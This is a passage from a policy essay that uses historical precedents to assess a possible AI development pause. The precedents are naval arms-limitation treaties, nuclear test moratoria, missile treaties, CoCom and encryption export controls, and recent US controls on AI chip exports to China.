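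The same three governments met in Geneva in 1927 to extend the limits to smaller warships, but failed. Each misjudged what the others wanted, an American admiral threatened Japan with an arms race, and no president or prime minister staked his reputation on the result. *Peace and Disarmament*, a history of naval arms control between the wars, argues that the failure helped prepare the way for the next conference, in London in 1930. By then the stock market had crashed and all three governments wanted to save money again. They extended the halt on battleships by five years, to the end of 1936, and limited their smaller warships too.

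The 1922 treaty shows that rivals can agree on a serious halt within three months, which would be fast enough for most supporters of an AI pause. But after the Geneva talks failed, governments took three years to reach the London treaty, even though they already had a working agreement to build on.

### Cruisers, carriers and overweight ships

The Washington treaty set no limit on the number of cruisers, which were smaller and faster than battleships. Britain thought it needed 70 to patrol its empire and refused to limit the total. The delegates instead limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, and navies then treated that maximum as the normal size. In the five years after the treaty, Britain started building almost twice as much warship tonnage as the United States and Japan combined.

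Aircraft carriers gained even more from the halt. The treaty let a navy convert up to two capital ships into carriers instead of scrapping them. The United States converted the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga*, and Japan converted the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, which later took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor. A U.S. Navy history suggests that the drafters may not have intended to encourage this shift to carriers. American admirals also responded to the limits by asking for longer-range submarines and more naval aircraft. The halt on battleships therefore pushed money and talent towards the weapons that replaced them.

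Some governments cheated, mostly on ship weight. According to Naval Gazing's *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018), Japan's Mogami-class cruisers were probably the worst case. Japan also built them with 6-inch guns on mounts that could take 8-inch ones, and fitted the larger guns after the treaties had ended. Italy understated the size of its cruisers and later its battleships. The United States listed the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga* at 33,000 tons, the legal maximum for a converted carrier, when they displaced 36,000. It justified the excess by claiming the treaty's allowance for protecting older ships against air and submarine attack.

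Japan found a different gap in the treaty, which defined an aircraft carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons. Japan designed a smaller carrier, the *Ryūjō*, that would not count. The London treaty of 1930 closed the gap. Its text, in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, includes rules for carriers of 10,000 tons or less.

Naval Gazing estimates that a navy could hide an excess of perhaps 30 percent on one ship, and that anything larger became increasingly obvious. Nobody hid an entire battleship during the halt. Under a cap on compute, developers might similarly exceed the limit by a modest amount and argue about how to measure it. That would matter much less than a secret project on the scale of the Soviet germ weapons programme.

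### Japan withdraws

Many Japanese naval officers had hated the 60 percent ratio from the start. The London treaty allowed Japan almost 70 percent of the American tonnage in smaller warships, but little more than 60 percent in the heavy cruisers that its admirals cared about most. Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi needed the emperor's support to get the treaty approved. An ultranationalist shot him six weeks later, and opponents of the treaties gradually drove their supporters out of the navy's leadership.

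In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. It demanded a fleet as large as America's or Britain's, and when both countries refused, its delegates walked out of a second London conference on 15 January 1936. In the 1920s politicians had thought that cutting military spending would help the economy, but by the mid-1930s many thought that building warships would. American and British leaders made little effort to save the treaty system because they expected to win an arms race.

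Germany was not a party to the Washington treaty, which weakened the agreement in Europe. In 1935 Britain signed a separate naval deal that let Germany exceed the limits set after the First World War. France then began building more battleship tonnage than the Washington treaty allowed, and answered British complaints by pointing to the German deal.

Britain, the United States and France signed a weaker treaty in March 1936. The *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (text on NavWeaps) limited the size and guns of each ship but not the total tonnage of each fleet. Britain began building two battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after the old treaties expired. The United States began building one that October. In November Japan began building the *Yamato*, which displaced about 64,000 tons, nearly twice the old limit for a battleship.

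The halt lasted about 15 years. It ended because Japan, one of the three main powers, decided the terms were unfair, not because anyone exposed the overweight ships. Japan's two years of notice gave the others time to prepare. In 1934 Congress approved more than 100 new ships, to be built over eight years.

### The test moratorium of 1958

By the late 1950s fallout had made nuclear testing unpopular around the world. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened talks on a test ban in Geneva on 31 October 1958, and each promised, without signing a treaty, to stop testing while the talks continued. The two superpowers rushed to test before the deadline and set off about 111 devices in 1958, up from 48 the year before. The Soviet Union tested two more in the first days of November. AI developers who knew a pause was coming would have the same reason to hurry.

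President Eisenhower first offered to stop testing for a year, and later extended the offer to the end of 1959. He then declared that the United States was free to resume but would give notice first. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said his country would not test unless the Western powers did. France was outside the arrangement and tested its first bomb in February 1960. Soviet officials later cited the French tests as one reason for resuming their own.

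In July 1961, while the talks were still open and a crisis over Berlin was growing, Khrushchev told his weapons scientists that tests would restart that autumn. The government announced this at the end of August and resumed testing on 1 September. By the end of the year, the Soviet Union had set off more than 50 devices. One had a yield of about 50 megatons, over three times that of the largest American test. Such a series must have taken months to prepare, but preparing it did not break the moratorium, which covered only explosions.

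President Kennedy ordered a return to underground testing, and the first American test followed on 15 September. The United States was much less ready to test in the atmosphere and did not do so until late April 1962, nearly eight months after the Soviet Union. The side that had prepared during the halt therefore gained a temporary lead. An AI pause that banned large training runs but let companies keep building data centres and planning the next models would make a similar lead possible.

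### A ban on some tests

American, British and Soviet negotiators had spent years disagreeing about how many inspections a full nuclear test ban would need. In July 1963 they met in Moscow and agreed on a narrower treaty in ten days. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance. It still allowed underground tests, so it did not need inspectors.

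Barnett cites the moratorium on above-ground tests as one that became permanent, which is a fair description of the 1963 treaty. The United States, Britain and Russia have kept to it for 63 years. But it did not stop them from developing nuclear weapons, and the two superpowers carried out roughly two-thirds of all their tests after 1963. France and China did not join, and France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. The battleship treaty and the 1963 ban were both quick to negotiate because they needed no inspectors, and both left rivals a way to keep competing.

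In a 1974 treaty, the superpowers also agreed not to test devices larger than 150 kilotons underground. Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* notes that the treaty was still held up in the US Senate in the Reagan years because of arguments over Soviet cheating. It took effect only in 1990.

In August 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev halted Soviet nuclear tests unilaterally. He extended the halt several times and invited the United States to join, but the Americans kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987 after about 18 months. This is the closest nuclear precedent for a country that pauses AI alone in the hope that its rival will follow.

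The next halt has lasted much longer. The Soviet Union held its last test in 1990, and the United States held its last on 23 September 1992. Congress imposed a nine-month moratorium on American testing that year, President Clinton then extended it, and the halt has now continued for 34 years.

### A test ban that never took effect

In 1996 the UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions. It can take effect only after 44 named countries ratify it, and nine have not. According to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. In all, 179 countries have ratified the treaty.

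Governments have mostly acted as though the treaty were in force. They had carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests by the late 1990s, but have carried out fewer than 12 in the past three decades. The last was North Korea's in September 2017, and in January 2026 the period without a test became the longest since 1945 (Lendon, 2026, *Good news*).

The halt has lasted partly because the leading nuclear powers need tests less than they did in 1961. The United States has carried out 1,030 tests and Russia and the Soviet Union 715, so their scientists have plenty of data, and they can study old warheads with computer simulations and laboratory experiments. China has carried out only 45. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, interviewed experts who agreed that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and use the chance to catch up. The halt therefore protects the American lead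 in knowledge.

President Trump has nevertheless put the halt in nuclear testing in doubt. In October 2025 he said he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Some people thought he meant nuclear explosions and others thought he meant missiles. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, pointed out that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests American warheads, and does so all the time in various ways. A week after Trump's statement, President Putin told the Russian military to begin preparing for its own tests.

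In February 2026 a senior State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, said that the United States was ready to carry out low-yield explosive nuclear tests to match tests he said China and Russia had carried out in secret. *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests* (Tandon, 2026) reported that his main evidence was a small tremor recorded in Kazakhstan on 22 June 2020. China called the accusation a lie. The organisation that monitors the test ban said it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test, but its sensors can identify only explosions equivalent to at least 500 tonnes of TNT. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found no conclusive evidence either way.

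No country had announced a new nuclear explosion by September 2026, when The Korea Times reported UN warnings that any new test could set off an arms race. But the argument shows how a halt can break down over violations too small to prove. Under an AI pause, any training run close to the smallest size that monitors can detect could cause a similar dispute.

### How two missile treaties ended

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles in three years. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied. The Trump administration gave six months' notice of withdrawal in February 2019, and the treaty ended that August. Sixteen days later the United States tested a missile the treaty would have banned.

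The INF Treaty ended when the United States withdrew, citing an alleged Russian violation. Another reason was that China, which had never joined, had built a large force of the missiles the treaty banned. American officials openly complained that the treaty held back the United States but not China.

New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it. It had taken effect in February 2011 for ten years and allowed only one extension, of up to five years, which the two governments used in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, although Putin offered in September 2025 to keep to the limits for another year. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, says the two main obstacles to an extension were Russia's war in Ukraine and American worries that the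 US arsenal was too small now that China was expanding its own.

China was outside both treaties, just as France was outside the 1958 moratorium and Germany the Washington treaty. None of these countries ended a halt by itself, but each gave a member a reason, or at least an excuse, to leave. The United States and China are well ahead of other countries in AI, so a deal between them might avoid this problem for a few years. But the longer the deal lasted, the more time a third country would have to catch up.

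### What the durations suggest

The table lists seven halts and limits. The last two are included for how they ended, since they restricted finished weapons and not development.

| Halt | Start | End | Duration | Cause of ending | What replaced the banned activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New battleships | February 1922 | December 1936 | 15 years | Japan's withdrawal | Cruisers, carriers and aircraft |
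| US, British and Soviet nuclear tests | November 1958 | September 1961 | 2 years 10 months | Open Soviet resumption | Weapon design and preparation for tests |
| Tests in the air, in space and under water | October 1963 | Still in place | 63 years | None | Underground tests |
| Soviet nuclear tests alone | August 1985 | February 1987 | 18 months | Soviet resumption after the US kept testing | Design work |
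| US and Russian nuclear tests | September 1992 | Still in place, though disputed | 34 years | None | Simulations and laboratory experiments |
| Intermediate-range missiles (INF) | June 1988 | August 2019 | 31 years | US withdrawal after an alleged violation | Missiles on ships and aircraft |
| Long-range nuclear forces (New START) | February 2011 | February 2026 | 15 years | Expiry | Weapons outside the limits, such as Russia's nuclear torpedo |

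All seven halts lasted more than a year, far longer than the 60 to 90 days Amodei has asked for. The sample leaves out halts that collapsed too quickly for anyone to remember, and Germany's lull in submarine attacks in 1915 lasted only about four months. Even so, rivals that have actually stopped seem more likely than not to stay stopped for a year.

Longer pauses are harder to forecast. Their length seems to depend more on whether the activity is still producing large gains than on whether a treaty is in force. The American and Russian halt on nuclear testing has lasted 34 years without one. Weapon designers still had a great deal to learn from tests in 1961, when an earlier moratorium ended after less than three years. By 1992 they had much less to learn. AI is improving very quickly, so in this respect it is closer to nuclear weapons in 1958, and two to three years may be a better guess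 for the length of an AI pause than 15 or 30.

Governments extended the battleship halt, the 1958 nuclear test moratorium, Gorbachev's test moratorium, the American test moratorium of 1992 and New START beyond their first end dates, so a pause that Congress ordered for 90 days could well last longer. But a final date is still a risk, because limits can end automatically if governments fail to agree on new ones, as New START's did.

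### Does a halt lead to a leap?

Some participants in the 2023 debate worried about a compute overhang, the gap between what developers have built and what the available hardware would let them build. If developers closed that gap all at once after a pause, safety researchers would have little time to study each new level of capability.

The gap depends on how long the pause lasts and how fast the inputs improve. Suppose better chips would let developers use 40 percent more compute each year for the same money. After a one-year pause they could immediately use 1.4 times as much as before, and after a five-year pause 1.4⁵, or about 5.4 times as much. If the pause reduced demand for chips and so halved the rate of improvement, the five-year figure would be 1.2⁵, or about 2.5. Even a full catch-up would only bring developers to where they would have been without a pause, but much more abruptly.

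In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (AI Impacts, December 2023), Jeffrey Heninger looked for historical cases of overhang. He used 21 case studies from AI Impacts' earlier work on sudden technological progress and a database with 135 entries on the cost and production of technologies. He searched several hundred graphs for a steady trend, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the trend. Where he found this pattern, he checked whether something outside the technology had caused the pause and whether better inputs had driven the later growth. He also looked at technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again.

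His closest match was the land speed record. The Second World War stopped progress in 1939, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. After a jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963, speeds rose very quickly for two years, almost reaching the old trend, and then progress stopped again. Optical cables and particle accelerators also had pauses followed by rapid growth, but technical difficulties caused those pauses, not a ban. He could not find good data on the cost of alcohol after Prohibition, but Americans drank less afterwards than before, which does not suggest a sudden fall in price.

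Heninger concluded that overhang is uncommon because governments seldom lift a ban completely, investors and skilled workers leave a restricted field, and suppliers have less reason to improve their products when they lose a major customer. AI developers buy a large share of advanced chips, so the last reason applies strongly to AI.

The result is weaker than the several hundred graphs behind it suggest. Very few technologies have had a pause imposed from outside and then lifted, so overhang had few chances to appear. Most of the technologies also had no rivals racing to master them.

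The naval treaties are a more relevant test. A reader commenting on *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* noted that the US Navy's tonnage grew almost sixfold between 1940 and 1945. Heninger checked the data and found something like overhang for the United States and possibly for Italy, but not for the other great powers. A naval specialist then told him that the figures mixed warships with support ships and were too unreliable to use. The war is also a simpler explanation for most of the growth.

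The ships' designs are better evidence, and they show no leap above the old trend after the halt. In 1921 Japan was planning battleships of about 47,500 tons with 18-inch guns. The *Yamato*, begun 16 years later, had guns of the same size and was about a third heavier. By comparison, the largest capital ships had more than doubled in size between 1906 and 1920. Britain's new battleships of 1937 were smaller than those it had planned in 1921, partly because it still observed the limits in the 1936 treaty. According to Naval Gazing, the long halt had also badly damaged the private companies that built British battleships. The rapid progress was in naval aircraft, whose development the treaties had never stopped.

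Nuclear testing shows a clearer catch-up after a halt. The two superpowers averaged about 80 tests a year in 1957 and 1958, none in 1959 and 1960, and about 122 a year in 1961 and 1962. Their laboratories had kept working during the moratorium and had new designs ready to test. The Berlin crisis of 1961 and the Cuban crisis of 1962 would have increased testing anyway, so the moratorium caused only part of the surge. But governments tend to end halts when relations are getting worse, and an AI pause that collapsed in a crisis would probably also be followed by a rush of development.

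The two cases suggest that a leap after a halt is likely if researchers keep their teams and designs ready, and unlikely if the industry shrinks. A short AI pause that stopped only training runs would more closely resemble the 1958 halt in nuclear testing, though it would leave less time for a gap to build up. A long pause that also restricted chip production would be more like the battleship halt.

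The Washington treaty provided for a gradual end to its halt in battleship building. From 1931, the United States and Britain could begin only one or two battleships a year, and they had to scrap old ships as the new ones entered service. This schedule never took effect, because the signatories extended the halt in 1930 and the treaty lapsed before building resumed.

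## Whether export bans hold: from CoCom to AI chips

If the United States and China paused AI development together, every other country would have time to catch up, unless the governments that control the supply of advanced chips withheld them from those countries. Governments have tried to withhold technology before, with mixed results. CoCom, a committee of the United States and its allies, restricted sales to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. The United States dropped most of its export controls on encryption software in 2000, after a decade of argument. It introduced controls on AI chips for China in October 2022 and has changed them every year since.

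### How CoCom worked

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, began work in Paris in 1950 with seven members. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a study for the US Congress, describes it as a gentlemen's agreement that its founders probably never wrote down. Members kept lists of arms, nuclear materials and dual-use goods such as computers, and each government enforced the lists under its own laws. Decisions had to be unanimous because they were not legally binding. CoCom worked in secret, and West German officials thought it would collapse if national parliaments had to ratify it.

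American aid held CoCom together at first. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe nearly $6.3 billion in aid, while Western Europe's trade with the East came to about $1.8 billion. The Battle Act provided for cutting off aid to countries that sold restricted goods to communist states, but Washington never used it, and by 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid. The embargo list peaked at 285 items in January 1952, during the Korean War, and fell to 118 by July 1958. It then grew again and stayed close to 150 from 1969 to 1976. These counts are a rough measure because one item can cover far more goods than another. They suggest that CoCom eroded quickly after the Korean War, then held for a long time without the leverage that had created it.

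Members could ask for exceptions and usually got them. In 1977 CoCom considered 1,087 requests and turned down 31. The United States objected in 30 of those 31 cases. Yet its own companies accounted for about half of the exceptions that CoCom approved between 1971 and 1975, partly because they led the world in computers. The allies complained that American reviews took too long, and some suspected Washington of delaying their sales to help American competitors.

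In July 1978 President Carter blocked the American company Sperry-Univac from selling a computer to Tass, the Soviet news agency. He reversed the decision nine months later, but a French firm eventually won the contract, so Tass could still buy a computer. "When the real interests of a country are concerned, CoCom doesn't matter," one French official told the Office of Technology Assessment.

CoCom became stricter after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. According to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, Washington persuaded its partners to stop granting the Soviet Union exceptions to the general embargo. Supplier countries can therefore tighten an export ban again after years of loosening it if something alarms them.

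In the best-known breach, soon afterwards, the Norwegian arms company Kongsberg and a Japanese subsidiary of Toshiba sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled machine tools that could make quieter submarine propellers. The sale was worth $17 million and became public in 1987. Lichenstein (1987), in *How Export Controls Defend the National Interest*, treated such revelations about America's allies as evidence of how much the controls mattered. Congress imposed sanctions on Toshiba, and people in Washington put the damage at $30 billion. *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, from the American diplomats' association AFSA, objects that this figure depended mostly on an exaggerated claim about the entire US nuclear submarine fleet.

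The Toshiba case shows that one small sale can do a lot of harm when the goods are machines that make other things. Chipmaking equipment poses a similar risk, since one diverted machine can produce chips for years. A single smuggled crate of AI chips would do less harm, because a developer needs thousands of chips to train a frontier model.

### How far CoCom delayed Soviet technology

The best evidence comes from the Farewell papers, Soviet documents that French intelligence obtained. The National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest* reports that Soviet collectors met more than 3,500 specific requests for Western hardware and documents between 1976 and 1980. About 70 percent of the items they acquired were under export control. This is a share of what the Soviets obtained, so it doesn't show what share of controlled technology got through.

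Other evidence suggests the controls did slow the Soviet Union down. It met only about a third of its requirements each year and often paid at least twice the market price for technology it bought illegally. The National Academies' *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls* concluded in 1987 that the controls raised costs and caused delays but rarely stopped a determined Soviet effort. With similar costs and delays, outsiders would struggle to overtake anyone during a pause of a year or two, but the same level of leakage could let them catch up over 15 years.

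Only one major study had tried to put a value on the benefits of export controls. In 1985 experts working for the US Defense Department examined a sample of mostly rejected applications to export to the Soviet bloc. They judged that 79 of the roughly 2,000 applications involved militarily important technology, and estimated that approving those 79 would have saved the Soviet Union between $6.6 billion and $13.3 billion over 13 years. But they did not check whether the Soviets had obtained the same technology elsewhere or could have used it.

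The Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds* reported an estimate that export controls also cost the US economy $9.3 billion and 188,000 jobs in 1985 alone. Comparing the two figures directly would be biased against the controls, because the benefit covers 79 proposed sales to the Soviet bloc, while the cost covers a system in which about 90 percent of license applications were for exports to non-communist countries. That breadth also weakened enforcement. One American customs officer abroad told the National Academies, "We spend most of our time chasing after PCs."

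By the mid-1980s the Soviet Union was at least seven years behind in electronics, according to estimates in Asia Times, which gives CoCom much of the credit. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* also judges that CoCom worked "for all intents and purposes". Soviet planning would probably have produced some of the lag without an embargo, though, and nobody has worked out how much of it CoCom caused. *Minding the Gap* (Cappiello, 2010) found that changes in Western controls during the 1960s led to changes in Soviet policy, and that policies on both sides widened the gap. *Discovering Eastern European PCs by hacking them. Today* (2019) describes how engineers in Eastern Europe cloned Western home computers, most often the British ZX Spectrum. Cloning got them computers but kept them behind the companies they were copying.

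CoCom closed in March 1994, after the Soviet Union dissolved. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced it two years later, had more members, including Russia, and lets each government decide for itself what to export. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (2019) notes that Wassenaar lacked CoCom's explicit purpose of keeping weapons from the Soviet bloc and China.

### Why the encryption controls failed

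Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. The US government treated strong encryption as a munition, and for much of the 1990s it generally let companies export only products with short keys, at first 40 bits long. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, so a 128-bit key has 2⁸⁸ times as many possible values as a 40-bit one. By 1997 researchers using ordinary workstations could break a 40-bit key within hours.

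The controls failed partly because software is easy to copy. In 1991 the American programmer Philip Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. Supporters also printed the program's source code as a book, which they could legally export, and people overseas scanned it.

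Foreign companies meanwhile sold strong encryption too, so the American limits drove customers away from American companies without keeping the technology from foreign buyers. Software makers and banks lobbied hard against the limits, since online sales depended on secure payments. In January 2000 the Clinton administration allowed exports of most consumer encryption products with keys of any length, after a government review.

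Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, argues that governments find physical goods much easier to control than things like software, and urges caution about using encryption as a model for governing AI. Developers train frontier AI models on physical chips, but a finished model is a file of numbers called weights, which people can copy as easily as the encryption program PGP. The Biden administration placed some model weights under export control in January 2025, and the Trump administration formally removed that control in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Under a pause, suppliers might keep outsiders from training new frontier models, but they couldn't recall models whose weights developers had already published.

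### Four years of chip controls

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export control agency, restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, responded by making slower versions it could still sell there, and the US government later restricted some of those too. The main changes since then have included both tighter and looser controls.

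| Date | Change in US policy | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Tougher limits on chips and chipmaking equipment | Tighter |
| December 2024 | New controls on high-bandwidth memory and more foreign-made products | Tighter |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system | Tighter, but never enforced |
| April 2025 | Halt to sales of Nvidia's H20 in China | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser |
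| July 2025 | Permission to resume H20 sales | Looser |
| November 2025 | Ban on Nvidia's B30A, a weakened version of its Blackwell chip | Tighter |
| December 2025 | Permission to sell the more powerful H200 to approved customers, with a 25 percent charge | Looser |
| November 2026 | Limits on renting chips to Chinese companies through data centres abroad | Tighter |

The United States could not control advanced chips alone. Japan and the Netherlands make machines that advanced chip factories need, and both introduced controls on some of them in 2023. American rules also cover many foreign products made with US technology. In the 1980s, most CoCom members refused to help enforce similar claims, citing sovereignty. Allied support still has limits. The AI Diffusion Rule came closer than any other policy to the worldwide chip control that a wide pause would need, but the Trump administration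 abandoned it within four months, amid protests from industry and partner governments (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)).

The H20 decision looked like bargaining. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said in July 2025 that allowing the sales was part of a trade deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. Officials seem to have had a different reason for allowing H200 sales. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that they wanted to slow China's move to its own chips while still withholding Nvidia's best products.

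### Smuggled chips and rented chips

Chinese companies have got around the controls by smuggling and renting chips. According to dpa-AFX's *Neue US-Einschränkungen für Export von KI-Chips*, US prosecutors allege that one group of smugglers used hair dryers to move serial-number labels from servers bound for China onto dummy servers, which would have fooled an inspector who only counted labels.

No reliable public count of smuggled chips exists, but one suspected case suggests the possible scale. Megaspeed, a Singapore company with data centres in Malaysia, bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). US authorities suspect it of diverting some to China, which Megaspeed denies. At an assumed price of $40,000 each, it would have bought about 120,000 chips, and one percent of those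 would be 1,200.

Renting chips abroad was simpler, and the older controls covered shipments but not remote access. The White House says that the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia servers in Thailand, as Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation recounts in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*. The rule of 16 November 2026 requires a license to supply advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that gives companies based in China, or their subsidiaries, more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also requires licenses for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for American companies, and the Commerce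 Department may penalise countries that tolerate evasion. In the days before the rule appeared, Chinese AI companies were hurrying to reserve capacity abroad, much as the superpowers rushed to test nuclear weapons before the 1958 moratorium.

The rule also exposed a disagreement inside the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security stated in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had recently accused Lutnick's department of holding up tougher controls. Trump defended Lutnick, saying he had not wanted to damage relations with China. If so, diplomacy had weakened the controls even though they formally remained in place.

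John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, took a harder line, saying in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that America's best chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". China's Foreign Ministry called the rule economic coercion and accused Washington of interfering in China's trade with other countries.

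The next day Nvidia announced, without explaining why, that it had stopped shipping even the older chips it was allowed to sell to China. It had sold $2.4 billion of them in the previous quarter (The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*). Jensen Huang, the chief executive who had argued most strongly for those sales, had resigned days earlier after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive.

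### Have the controls slowed Chinese AI?

People who think the controls work can point to how hard Chinese companies try to evade them. Martin Lau, president of the Chinese technology company Tencent, said the November rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. The newspaper also describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models suggesting developers had trained them on banned Blackwell chips. If that is right, the ban failed badly to keep Blackwell chips from Chinese developers, but it also means Chinese companies still preferred foreign hardware to their own. In late 2025 a Washington think tank estimated that even the weakened B30A would be more than twice as powerful as the best chip from Huawei, the main Chinese supplier.

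The opposing argument is that the controls created Nvidia's Chinese competitors. Huawei's chips have improved considerably since 2022, and Nvidia's Chinese market share had fallen to nothing before Trump allowed the H200. After the B30A ban, Huang predicted that China "will win" the AI race. The Decoder's *U.S. blocks Nvidia's downsized AI chip* adds that subsidised electricity lowers Chinese companies' cost of running less efficient domestic chips. Huang had billions of dollars in sales at stake, which is a reason to treat his prediction cautiously but not to dismiss it.

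The Chinese government's behaviour weakens the substitution argument. It told companies to avoid Nvidia's products while some were still legal to buy. When the US allowed exports of the H200, Chinese regulators considered requiring companies that imported it to buy domestic chips as well. The controls gave Huawei more customers sooner, but the government wanted a domestic chip industry regardless of the controls, so selling China more Nvidia chips would probably not have kept it dependent on them for long.

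Both sides may therefore be right about different periods. The controls probably slow Chinese developers now and also help China build chips that will make the controls less useful later. The estimated American lead of six to twelve months doesn't show which side is right, because nobody knows how large the lead would be without the controls.

### What wears a ban down

A ban is harder to maintain when there are more suppliers. Suppose each supplier country independently had a 5 percent chance of abandoning a ban in any year. With three suppliers, the chance that at least one would leave within a year is about 14 percent. With 17, the number of countries that took part in CoCom, it is about 58 percent. Real governments influence one another, and a ban can survive one defection, but the calculation shows why a ban on encryption exports could not hold and why one on advanced chips has a better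 chance, since only a few countries can make the most advanced chips or the machines used to produce them.

Lost sales turn companies against a ban. In one quarter of 2025, Nvidia's revenue from China fell from $5.5 billion to $2.8 billion, and the company later lobbied against the limits on remote access. An AI pause could strengthen this opposition, because if companies in the pausing countries bought fewer chips for training, the most eager buyers would be in the countries that had refused to join.

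Those complaints are persuasive when foreign substitutes exist, because a ban then costs money without denying anyone the technology. In 1988 Congress passed an amendment that barred the United States from keeping national security controls of its own on goods that buyers could get from other countries, according to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991). The same reasoning could undermine chip controls once Huawei sells comparable products abroad.

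A government is also likely to loosen a ban when it wants something else from the target country. During the Korean War, CoCom's members restricted trade with China more severely than trade with the Soviet Union. In 1983, when China had become useful against Moscow, Washington gave China access to advanced technology while keeping strict controls on the Soviets (Hoover Institution's *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China*). That change took decades, whereas the trade of H20 chips for magnets took months. Chip controls are therefore likely to loosen when Washington badly needs a concession from Beijing, and to tighten after a scandal or a security scare.

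### A ban that the rival has accepted

The targeted countries opposed all three bans. The Soviet Union paid for a large smuggling effort, and Chinese companies have had strong reasons to look for gaps. If China had agreed to a pause, its government would have a reason to police its own companies, and the remaining smugglers would mostly be buying for smaller and poorer countries. Inspectors could also count chips inside China, which export officials in Washington cannot do.

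The Nuclear Suppliers Group is the closest precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union were founding members in the mid-1970s and agreed to limit what they sold to countries that might want a nuclear bomb. CoCom was still withholding Western technology from the Soviet Union at the time, so rivals can evidently work together to keep a technology from third countries without trusting each other much. But the group did not stop Pakistan, which bought parts for its enrichment plant from European companies and later tested a bomb.

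China would have to join such an arrangement as a supplier, because Huawei could otherwise sell chips to the countries outside it. The more the present controls encourage China to build its own chip industry, the harder it would be for the United States and its allies to enforce a wide pause without Chinese help, and the more Beijing could ask for in return.

Washington could offer to relax the controls as part of a deal, which might persuade Beijing to join. The H20 trade suggests that both governments are willing to bargain over chips. But with more Nvidia chips, China could resume training faster if the pause broke down. Supplying chips only for civilian uses, in data centres that inspectors could visit, would reduce that risk, but it would require a kind of access that rivals have usually been reluctant to grant.

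## Bans and moratoria on civilian research and technology

Governments and scientists have sometimes stopped or delayed promising civilian technologies at home, usually with no treaty or rival involved. These cases are most relevant to a country that pauses AI alone, and to how long any pause would last.

In the 2023 debate over an AI pause, Matthew Barnett feared that a pause might never end. He distinguished moratoria that ended quickly, such as the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research and the 2014 American pause on gain-of-function research, from those that became indefinite bans, such as the ones on human cloning and on editing the genes of human embryos. He estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end date would delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years.

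### Recombinant DNA

By the early 1970s biologists could cut DNA from one species, join it to DNA from another, and put the result into bacteria that copied it as they multiplied. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was working with genes from a monkey virus that can cause tumours. A colleague worried that these genes might get into *E. coli*, a laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg could not be certain that his staff were safe, so he paused the work.

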